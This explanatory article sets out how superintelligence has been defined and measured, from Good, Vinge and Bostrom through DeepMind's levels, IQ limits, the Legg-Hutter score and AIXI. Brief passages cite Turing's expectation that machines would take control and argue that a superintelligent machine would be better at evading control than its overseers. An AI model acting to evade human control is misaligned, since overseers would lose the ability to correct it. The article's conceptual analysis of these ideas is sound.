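# The concept of superintelligence: what it means, why it remains a hypothesis, and how transhumanists have used it

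## What is a superintelligence, and where did the idea come from?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. The word now usually refers to a machine, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), but it also covers a human whose mind has grown far beyond the present human range. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the mid-twentieth century, and transhumanists have placed some of their largest hopes in it. They hold that people may, and should, use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing, disease and the ceiling on human intelligence.

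### Bostrom's definitions

The definitions of superintelligence that later writers quote most come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind included social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He used estimates of the brain's processing power and of the growth of computing to forecast that superhuman artificial intelligence would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

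In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom reworded his definition, so that the term covers "any intellect" if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study group on the book, introduced this definition early on, warning its members that it was vague but promising that it would become clearer later.

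In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, although both do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Faster links between its members might fix that problem, and Bostrom allowed that an ensemble of networked computers could qualify. The lasting reason to exclude the scientific community is therefore the claim that it is not one intellect, but the definition of superintelligence gives no measure of how closely many minds would have to join before they became one.

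By "greatly exceeds", Bostrom meant a wide margin, though he attached no number to it. "Cognitive performance" limits the comparison to thinking, so the superhuman strength, speed and stamina that machines already have, as Bostrom (2014) noted in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, do not count. He expected superhuman intelligence to follow one day, while granting that this was "not certain to occur".

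"Humans" is the least precise word in the sentence. It could mean the average person, and a mind that outdid the average person everywhere might still lose to a specialist in every field. The 1998 wording avoids this problem by specifying the best human brains. So does another of Bostrom's definitions, which covers intellects that far outdo "the best current human minds" across many very general cognitive domains. The AI researcher Wilks (2019) quotes it in a critical lecture and says Bostrom concedes that it is vague. An intellect that had to beat the best person in each field would face a standard that no actual person meets, since nobody is both the best physicist and the best negotiator alive. The word "current" sets the standard by people as they are now. If technology later raised everyone's intelligence a great deal, those people could all be superintelligent by today's standard without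 standing out from one another.

The remaining phrase in Bostrom's definition is "virtually all domains of interest". The definition needs "virtually" because some contests limit how well anyone can do. In tic-tac-toe, a careful player can always force a draw, so no intellect can beat a careful human. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work, covers such cases by requiring a superintelligence either to outperform all humans by a significant margin or to perform as well as anyone possibly could. "Of interest" allows a superintelligence to fail at things nobody cares about, but it doesn't specify whose interest counts. That would matter for abilities such as humour or moral judgement, where people disagree both about their importance and about who has them.

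Both definitions leave open what the intellect is made of, so a biologically enhanced person could qualify. The 1998 paper mentions a digital computer, networked computers and "cultured cortical tissue or what have you", and the 2014 definition is just as broad, since it covers "any intellect".

Both definitions also leave open whether the intellect is conscious. Bostrom said so explicitly in 1998, and the 2014 definition implies it by using the word "performance", which concerns what a mind can do. A machine with no inner life would satisfy both definitions if it performed well enough. An argument that machines cannot be conscious would therefore rule out superintelligent machines only if some of the required abilities depend on consciousness.

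### Narrow and general ability

Wilks explains that a superintelligence must outperform people in many domains because machines have long done so in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. In the most famous case, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?*, a University of Notre Dame teaching text, gives a simplified account of how Deep Blue worked. On each turn, the machine considered a range of possible moves, a range of replies to each move, and so on. It then favored the moves that led to positions with good scores.

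Deep Blue was a narrow superhuman system, a machine that beats every human in one field and lacks ability outside it. Its method of playing chess would not help anyone write a letter or diagnose a fever. Thousands of such systems, one for each field, would not necessarily add up to a superintelligence. By Bostrom's definition, the collection would have to be an intellect. It would also have to handle work that falls between fields, such as planning a hospital, which draws on medicine, engineering, budgeting and managing people. Even a long list of narrow skills may not amount to general ability, which includes combining skills and taking on tasks for which nobody prepared the machine.

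Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, use a stricter definition, requiring that it be able to carry out any cognitive task a human can. They complain, with some justice, that writers often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. A superintelligence would be far more capable than even the best humans, so AGI could exist without superintelligence if machines reached the human level and stayed there.

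The boundary between AGI and superintelligence would be blurred in practice. A computer that matched people in conversation and judgement would still be far better than them at arithmetic, so the first AGI would already be far superhuman at some things. By the definitions above, it would not be a superintelligence until it outperformed people at nearly everything.

### The word

The word is much older than the computer. Merriam-Webster's entry for *superintelligence* dates its first known use to about 1822. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, reports the same year from the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), which quotes an explanation of the word "providence" that calls God "the Divine Superintelligence". A superintelligence in this sense was a being, usually a spiritual one. From 1839 the word could also mean the power to grasp things beyond normal human understanding. By about 1876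 it could simply mean great intellectual power. That meaning survives in the OED's latest quotation, from 2007, about film nerds whose superintelligence compensates for their social and physical limitations. Merriam-Webster's entry for *superintelligent* dates the adjective's first known use to 1845.

Bostrom's usage is closest to the oldest of these meanings, without the theology. A superintelligence is again a being, and there could be several. Dictionaries define the word more loosely than he does. Merriam-Webster's definition covers an entity that surpasses humans in overall intelligence "or in some particular measure of intelligence". Deep Blue met the second of these criteria in 1997, though it was far from meeting Bostrom's definition.

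In Nexis, a database of news articles, Nerlich found that the earliest English-language use of "superintelligence" for machines was in a 1977 review of Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*, about a newsman who steers world events with the help of a self-aware artificial intelligence. In 1981 a newspaper article discussed a coming debate over "creating superintelligence", a decision its writer expected people to face "decades or centuries from now". Bostrom therefore did not coin the term and was not the first to apply it to machines. Nerlich also found that the word's frequency in Google's record of printed books stayed low until around 2014, the year Bostrom's book was published, and then rose sharply.

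An explainer in the Indian magazine Business Today instead credits the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann with the first use of "superintelligence", in the early 1950s, for the possibility that machines might surpass human intellect, but it cites no text. According to the dictionary evidence, the word was by then about 130 years old, so he was not the first to use it. He might still have been the first to apply it to machines, but confirming that would require a document.

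The closest thing to a primary source for the magazine's attribution is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial essay by a mathematician who had known him for 25 years. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The passage is an undated paraphrase, written after von Neumann's death, and it mentions neither "superintelligence" nor thinking machines. No known primary source supports the magazine's attribution. Most likely, someone confused "singularity" with "superintelligence" because later writers joined the two ideas.

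Alan Turing has perhaps the best claim to the idea in the early 1950s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early thinking about the dangers of AI, quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing describes the idea without using the word "superintelligence". He wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

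### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned the idea into an argument. Muehlhauser finds a version of the argument as early as 1959. In the volume *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) imagined a series of machines of increasing ability. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and a small further increase in cost would bring them to "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate this machine, teach it how its makers had constructed it, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good foresaw an "explosive development in science" at that stage.

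Good presented the idea again in talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished revising the written version in May 1964, according to an author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Nearly all later discussion goes back to the resulting paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It begins with the statement that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", by which Good meant a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.

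Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

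Good's argument falls short of the "simple and elegant proof" that Gizmodo has called it. His definition guarantees that the machine would design better machines than human engineers can. The further claim that improvements would keep coming, and quickly enough to be called an explosion, depends on how hard each improvement is, and is disputable. The argument also assumes that the first such machine exists, without giving any reason to think that people can build one.

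Good attached a condition to his remark about the last invention, which retellings such as El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's leave out. He wrote that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. This is a demanding condition, because evading control is partly an intellectual activity, and by definition the machine would be better at it than the people trying to control it.

Most of the paper presents a theory of how assemblies of nerve cells produce thought, which Good developed from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb. He believed that designers would need to understand the brain or human thought better before they could build an ultraintelligent machine, and that the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess about later machines, since other machines would design them. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent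 machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

Good's definition and Bostrom's are close relatives, and the differences show best side by side.

| Wording | What it applies to | Whom it must surpass | Over what range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | a machine | any human, however clever | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | an intellect | the best human brains | practically every field |
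| Bostrom's book, 2014 | any intellect | humans | virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom, as Wilks quotes him | intellects | the best current human minds | many very general cognitive domains |

An ultraintelligent machine is a kind of ASI. Taken literally, Good's "all" would exclude any machine that could do no better than draw at tic-tac-toe. Bostrom avoids this problem with the qualifiers "practically" and "virtually". El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reserve "ultraintelligence" for an AI that can also improve its own architecture. Good instead treated the ability to design better machines as a consequence of surpassing people at everything, and including it in the definition hides the step he was trying to establish.

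### Vinge's four routes

Good wrote only about machines, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described several ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He suggested that computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or that large computer networks and their users might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The connection between people and computers might also become so intimate that one could reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Only the computer route leads to an ASI in the plain sense, while the interface and biological routes lead to an altered person with superior intelligence.

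Vinge called the arrival of such an intelligence the singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces this use of the word to his 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*. He quoted Ulam's recollection, but thought von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technological progress in mind, "not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

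He also quoted Good's argument at length, but thought Good had not pursued its worst consequence. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than "humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

Vinge used the word "superintelligence" in passing without defining it, but he distinguished two things it might mean. He called a mind like ours that merely ran much faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would have a different kind of thinking, though he admitted that he could not say exactly what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would ever amount to human insight. He suspected that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the faster kind of mind.

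Vinge grouped the human routes under the name Intelligence Amplification, and this part of the essay matters most for transhumanism. He thought amplification was very probably easier than artificial intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in human beings. He also thought it was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. He supposed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test then in existence. Amplification in this sense falls far short of Bostrom's later threshold, since a top test score is no evidence of exceeding the best human minds in nearly every field. Vinge's proposals were also modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and engineers to build devices that would let people use networks away from their desks.

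Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer way to a singularity, since people would take part in it themselves. By the end of the essay he no longer claimed this. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one that started as a human.

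## How far above human ability must it be, and can that be measured?

Bostrom did not quantify "greatly exceeds", and Vinge could not say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. Other researchers have tried to define the threshold for superintelligence more precisely, but they differ on whom the machine must surpass, by how much, and at how many kinds of task.

### Levels above the human

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers placed two thresholds above the human level. He used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one with greater than human intelligence, and "AI++" for one with much greater intelligence, about as far above people as people are above small animals. In a later reply to commentaries on the essay, Chalmers described superintelligence as "intelligence of far greater than human levels", so only AI++ qualifies.

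The comparison with animals conveys a wide margin but gives no unit for measuring it. People can do things, such as reading, that small animals cannot do at all, so the gap can't be expressed as a difference in scores on a shared test. The labels also treat intelligence as one quantity and do not specify a range of tasks.

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind graded machines on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how many kinds of task they do that well. An "Emerging" machine equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. The next three levels require a machine to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" machine outperforms everyone. For generality, a machine is rated either narrow or general, and a general machine at the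 Superhuman level is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

"Skilled adults" here means adults who have the skill in question. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the middle levels harder to reach than they sound. It makes no difference at the top level, which requires a machine to outperform everyone.

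The top level does not require a machine to outperform humans by any particular margin. A machine that was slightly better than the world's best chemist, and slightly better than the best person in nearly every other field, would be an ASI. The comparison is with individuals, so this machine might still be worse at chemistry than a university department.

Morris and colleagues chose AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes better than the world's top scientists, as an example of a narrow superhuman system. They put Deep Blue one level lower, at the 99th percentile, although it beat Kasparov. They call these placements approximate. Deep Blue, for example, lost one match to Kasparov and won the next, so whether it outperformed every human depends on which match one counts.

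On the other axis, generality, Morris and colleagues' 2023 paper did not settle which tasks a test should include or what share of them a machine must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools. For a self-driving car, they argued, the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver.

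According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of it instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that the scale's choice of tests, certification of results and any future revisions remain tied to the institution that wrote it. Google DeepMind builds some of the machines that the scale would grade, so an outside body would be a better judge of whether one had reached the top level.

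*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, grades a general machine with uneven abilities by its floor, the level it reaches in every area. Abilities above that level are treated as spikes. On this reading, a machine with hundreds of superhuman skills is not an ASI until its weak areas are superhuman too. The 2023 definition required a given level on only most tasks, so the floor is stricter unless it also exempts a few tasks.

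### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues first published in June 2026, sets a far higher threshold. It defines AGI as a machine at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as a general intelligence with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. This definition of ASI is close to Bostrom's, but the report also requires ASI to outperform large groups of human experts.

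They compare an ASI with a group because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it would be odd to compare millions of copies with one person. The standard is the best that people recruited from the entire human population could achieve if they were well coordinated, whether that comes from one individual or from a team of the ideal size. An individual can set the standard for tasks where adding people doesn't help. For example, ten thousand people would probably not write a better sonnet than one good poet, so the machine would have to write better sonnets than the poet.

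Genewein and colleagues say an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. They compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The machine should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. If the group had 20,000 members, the machine would have to improve on 200,000 person-years of skilled work within about a year.

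The experts are limited to 2010 technology because better tools, schools and textbooks let people do more with the same brains. A machine that beat everyone alive in 2010 might lose to the people of 2040, whose tools might include other machines. Genewein and colleagues argue that if people may use any technology they can invent, they can match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. No machine could be superhuman by that standard. The 2010 limit avoids this problem because Genewein and colleagues think the experts could not build an ASI within ten years.

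If the date is fixed at 2010, a machine built in 2026 could draw on sixteen years of discoveries that the imagined experts lack, and part of its lead would come from those discoveries. A competent geneticist today could also outdo the experts of 2010 at editing genes, because researchers only turned the CRISPR system into an editing tool in 2012. A fair comparison would have to limit the machine to the knowledge those experts had.

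Nobody can hold the contest in any case, because the experts are hypothetical. Judges would have to estimate what the experts would have achieved, perhaps from the records of real projects. That might work for chip design, which has a long record of large teams and measurable results. It would be much harder for a problem that no large team has attempted.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that needs no date, which they called "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a machine is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. This still compares the machine with people, because the group could ignore it and do the work themselves. If they did better that way, the machine would not meet the definition.

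They rejected this version partly because it might set the bar much higher, if people could still add something to very powerful machines. They also thought it could mislead, because even if human thinking no longer improved the machine's work, people would still have to use the machine to get results they find worthwhile. This second reason shows that the test is ambiguous about whether deciding what is worth doing is part of the task. If it is, people may always contribute something, in which case no machine would pass. If it isn't, a machine could pass while people remained indispensable, so "obsolescence" would be the wrong name.

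### One machine, several verdicts

A machine that equaled the best living expert in every field, from chemistry to negotiation, but exceeded none of them would meet some of the thresholds and not others.

It seems to be AI+ by Chalmers's labels, because its combined abilities exceed any one person's, even though it doesn't surpass the best human in any single field. It is nowhere near AI++. It also doesn't meet Bostrom's definition if the comparison is with the best person in each field, because it only equals that person and the definition requires it to greatly exceed them.

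A machine that tied with the best person in every field would rate as an "Exceptional AGI" on the levels scale, because it would reach the 99th percentile but not outperform all humans. A tiny improvement in every field would make it an ASI. Even without improving, it might beat any one person at work that combines several fields, such as planning a hospital, so it could already count as superhuman if the test consisted mostly of such tasks.

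Genewein and colleagues say that a system at the level of human experts, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. A single copy would do worse than tens of thousands of experts on most large problems, but its owners could make more copies. Fifty thousand copies that cooperated well and ran ten times as fast as people might qualify as an ASI, even if no copy was cleverer than a human expert. The same program could then be an ASI in a large data centre but not on a single computer.

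| Threshold | Required margin | Range of tasks | Whom it must surpass | Verdict on one copy of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ | any | not specified | humans | probably passes |
| AI++ | about that of humans over small animals | not specified | humans | fails |
| Superhuman level, general | any | most cognitive tasks | every individual | fails by a hair, or passes on mixed tasks |
| DeepMind's ASI | ten years' work by the group, in about a year | virtually all | tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | fails |
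| Human obsolescence | people add virtually nothing | virtually all | the same machine with human help | fails |

### Why human scales give out

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a machine has crossed it. The usual method is to give the machine and a sample of people the same tests and see where the machine ranks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose doing this for ten mental faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Their sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, a broader group than the skilled adults of the levels scale. A machine at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues add that even a good sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, so such a result would need further scrutiny.

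A stricter test would require the machine to match the highest human score on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues mention this option but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Adding one exceptional person to a sample of a thousand can raise the maximum sharply while hardly changing the average. The chance that a random sample of a thousand includes the best of eight billion people is about one in eight million. It is therefore very hard to establish by sampling that a machine "outperforms 100% of humans." Researchers would have to seek out champions instead, as IBM did with Kasparov.

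Tools make the comparison even harder. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, since the parts are hard to separate and people will use them together. They concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Human test-takers usually have to work without such tools, so a machine's lead may shrink when people can use them too.

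Percentiles also don't measure how far apart scores are. One way to measure this is in standard deviations, which reflect how widely scores spread around their average. Morris and colleagues give an example in their 2026 paper from a mathematics contest in which the human average is 6.24 points and the standard deviation is 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 6.96 points above the average. Dividing by 3.5 gives 1.99 standard deviations.

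The contest has only 15 questions, so no machine can score more than 8.76 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the average. On the other example, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so a perfect score is less than 1.6 standard deviations above the average. A superintelligence and a very good student could get the same score on either test.

Harder tests would raise the ceiling, but Morris and colleagues also limit every score to within, for example, three standard deviations of the human average. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman skill would dominate the profile. On a task that no human can do, every person scores zero, so the standard deviation is zero and a machine that can do the task gets an infinite score. The limit is reasonable for their purpose, which is to show how uneven a machine's abilities are, but it gives the same score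 to a machine slightly above the limit and one a thousand times better.

Chojecki (2025) faces the same difficulty with a different design in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. He rates machines on ten axes, including planning, memory and economic output, and rescales each axis from 0 to 1. The top of the scale might be the performance of a team of experts, and anything better also counts as 1. He then combines the axes with a geometric mean, in which a weak score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. For two equally weighted axes at 0.9 and 0.4, the ordinary average is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.6, while Morris and colleagues' floor would be 0.4. The choice among these rules can decide which of two uneven machines ranks higher, and the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't determine which rule to use.

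Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, raises a problem that better tests would not solve. Evaluators cannot reliably confirm a performance that far exceeds their ability to tell good work from better, just as an instrument cannot resolve details finer than its precision. If two translations of a poem were both better than any human critic could produce, a critic might be unable to rank them.

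How much this matters depends on the field. A chess game has a winner whether or not the spectators understand the moves, and a computer can check a fully formal proof line by line. Human judges help least with qualities like general wisdom and social skill, which Bostrom's 1998 definition includes. Researchers could therefore show that a machine was superhuman in mathematics long before they could show that it was superhuman in virtually everything.

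### Why IQ cannot serve

Popular writing often describes superintelligence as an enormous IQ. An IQ score shows where a person stands within a population. Test publishers give the questions to a sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130.

An IQ of 190 is six standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion scores that high, or about eight people on Earth. At around 195, the expected number falls to one. A machine that outranked everyone would score somewhere above 195, whether it beat the cleverest person narrowly or by the margin of Chalmers's AI++. An IQ of 1,000 has no meaning, because no population is large enough for anyone to hold that rank.

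Scores well below 190 are already unreliable. In a sample of 2,000 people, only about three would score above 145, so higher scores rest mostly on the assumption that the bell curve still holds in that range. IQ also ranks people against each other instead of measuring an amount of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 150 does not have 50% more intelligence than someone with 100. And publishers reset the average to 100 when they revise a test, so the human baseline for IQ also moves.

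IQ also depends on the fact that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Because of this pattern, a short test can predict abilities it does not test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to the literature on human testing, even though that literature defines it.

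Machines need not follow the human pattern. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, did not indicate any skill with language. The same paper recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that a benchmark score measures skill rather than intelligence, and that with enough training data a developer can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. A machine could therefore get a very high IQ score and still fail at tasks that any person with the same score would find easy.

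### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), tried to measure intelligence without ranking anyone against people. They began with a verbal definition, which the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It is meant to apply to humans, animals and machines alike. Legg and Hutter then turned it into a formula:

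Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent whose intelligence the formula measures. Formally, it is a rule for choosing the next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which includes the task. It determines how the world responds to each action and how much reward the agent receives.
- Σ (capital sigma) is an instruction to add up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The rewards in each environment total at most 1.
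- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

To see how the formula works, suppose there are only three tasks, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, though real environments take far more bits to describe. The tasks' weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A is excellent at the simplest task and poor at the most complex one, while Agent B is the reverse.

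| Task | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Second | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Third | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 |
| Total | | | | | 0.5875 | 0.5375 |

A is more intelligent than B by this measure, although B does better on two of the three tasks. Success at the simplest task counts for more than success at the other two combined.

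The score avoids several problems with human scales. It does not depend on a sample of people, so it does not change when people get better tools, and it can measure ability beyond the best human's. In principle, it also supplies the unit that Chalmers's comparison lacks, because the same formula could be used to score a person, a mouse and a machine. This is why Genewein and colleagues refer to it when they define ASI. They treat intelligence as a continuum and require a significant difference in score between AGI and ASI, but do not say how large it must be. They add that they are not using the score literally.

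Using the measure literally would be a problem because the weights shrink so quickly as descriptions get longer. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one millionth, and almost everything people care about would take vastly more. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so the complex ones together can have only the weight that remains after the simple ones are counted. Two agents could therefore differ enormously in their ability at medicine or engineering and still have nearly equal scores.

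Legg and Hutter justified giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to connect intelligence with performance in many environments, but they reject this justification. They grant that simplicity can be well defined for algorithms, and say they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, science shows simplicity and complexity existing side by side, as when particles combine to form planets and galaxies.

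Dominitz and Manski's objection applies to only part of the weighting. There are infinitely many environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Any workable scheme has to give all but a few of them very small weights. But the mathematics does not determine which few should get larger weights, and they want a reason for that choice.

The score also requires every task to have a reward. Ng argues that the definition becomes less clear for behaviour without a well-defined goal or environment, such as generating pictures. Someone could invent a reward for good pictures, but they would have to decide what makes a picture good, which would bring human judgement back into a measure intended to avoid it.

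The score also measures something different from a test of a finished AI model. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, learns everything from scratch. Genewein and colleagues say it should therefore be compared with a model's design and training method, with performance averaged over a lifetime of learning. A model already trained on much of the internet should be compared with an agent that has already learned from the same data. The same problem would arise with an adult human, who already has decades of experience.

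### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a language designed for statistics may take a page in another. Kolmogorov complexity therefore depends on the reference machine, and the formula does not specify which machine to use.

Suppose a different reference machine reverses the complexities in the example, so that the first task takes 3 bits and the third takes 1. The agents and their rewards stay the same. A's score becomes 0.1125 + 0.125 + 0.05, or 0.2875, and B is now far ahead with 0.05 + 0.225 + 0.45, or 0.725.

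In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that for any agent that a computer can run, however stupid it looks, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. They concluded that the Legg-Hutter score, which Hutter had helped to invent, is subjective.

For an agent that follows some fixed routine, they designed a reference machine on which the shortest programs describe environments where the slightest departure from that routine leads to zero reward for ever. These environments carry nearly all the weight in the measure, and the routine is the best possible behaviour in them, so the agent scores as almost perfectly intelligent.

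One reply is that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. Any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length, so complexities measured on two machines differ by at most the interpreter's length. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers therefore often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit.

The reply works better for prediction than for the score. A predictor that starts with the wrong expectations can correct them as evidence comes in, but the weights in the formula are fixed in advance. A constant difference in a task's complexity, measured in bits, multiplies or divides its weight. An interpreter 100 bits long could change a task's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 1 followed by 30 zeros. Genewein and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice.

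They suggest instead choosing a reference machine that gives more weight to tasks people care about, or limiting the score to tasks of present and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that come with the full set of tasks, while changing the weights would be less disruptive. They also suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it, so that the data would largely determine which environments are likely. All these changes would make the score more relevant to our world, but they would also make it depend on what people find interesting, so two research groups with different interests could still rank the same agents differently.

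The objection is weaker when an agent is clearly superintelligent than when two agents are closely matched. In decision theory, as Dominitz and Manski explain, one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. The same idea applies to agents. An agent C that gets 0.95 on all three tasks would score 0.83125 under either ordering and beat both A and B each time, because no choice of weights can favour an agent that does worse at everything.

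A machine that outperformed people at every task would therefore rank above them on every reference machine, but the size of its lead would vary. C leads A by about 0.24 under the original ordering and by about 0.54 under the reversed one. A superintelligence has to be far ahead of people, so the score can't show whether a machine qualifies until someone justifies a choice of reference machine. If the machine outperformed people at only "virtually all" tasks, it might not even rank above them, because a perverse choice of reference machine could put most of the weight on the few tasks where people still win.

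### AIXI, the upper limit

Once the reference machine is fixed, the formula has a maximum, and Hutter defined the agent, called AIXI, that reaches it. The agent starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, weighting each as the Legg-Hutter score does. After every observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the rest. It then works out the average reward each possible plan would bring across the environments that remain plausible, and takes the first step of the best plan before observing again.

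AIXI explores when doing so raises its expected reward, so it needs no separate instruction to be curious. If opening an unfamiliar door is likely to reveal something that increases later rewards, the plan that includes opening it has the higher expected reward. AIXI stops once further exploring would reveal nothing useful. Its designer must still decide how it weighs immediate rewards against later ones, and no single weighting is correct for tasks without a fixed end.

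AIXI is the best agent on average, but it can lose in particular environments. A program built only for chess might beat it at chess, just as a specialist can beat a better-educated generalist. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the theoretical limit of superintelligence, above anything they call ASI.

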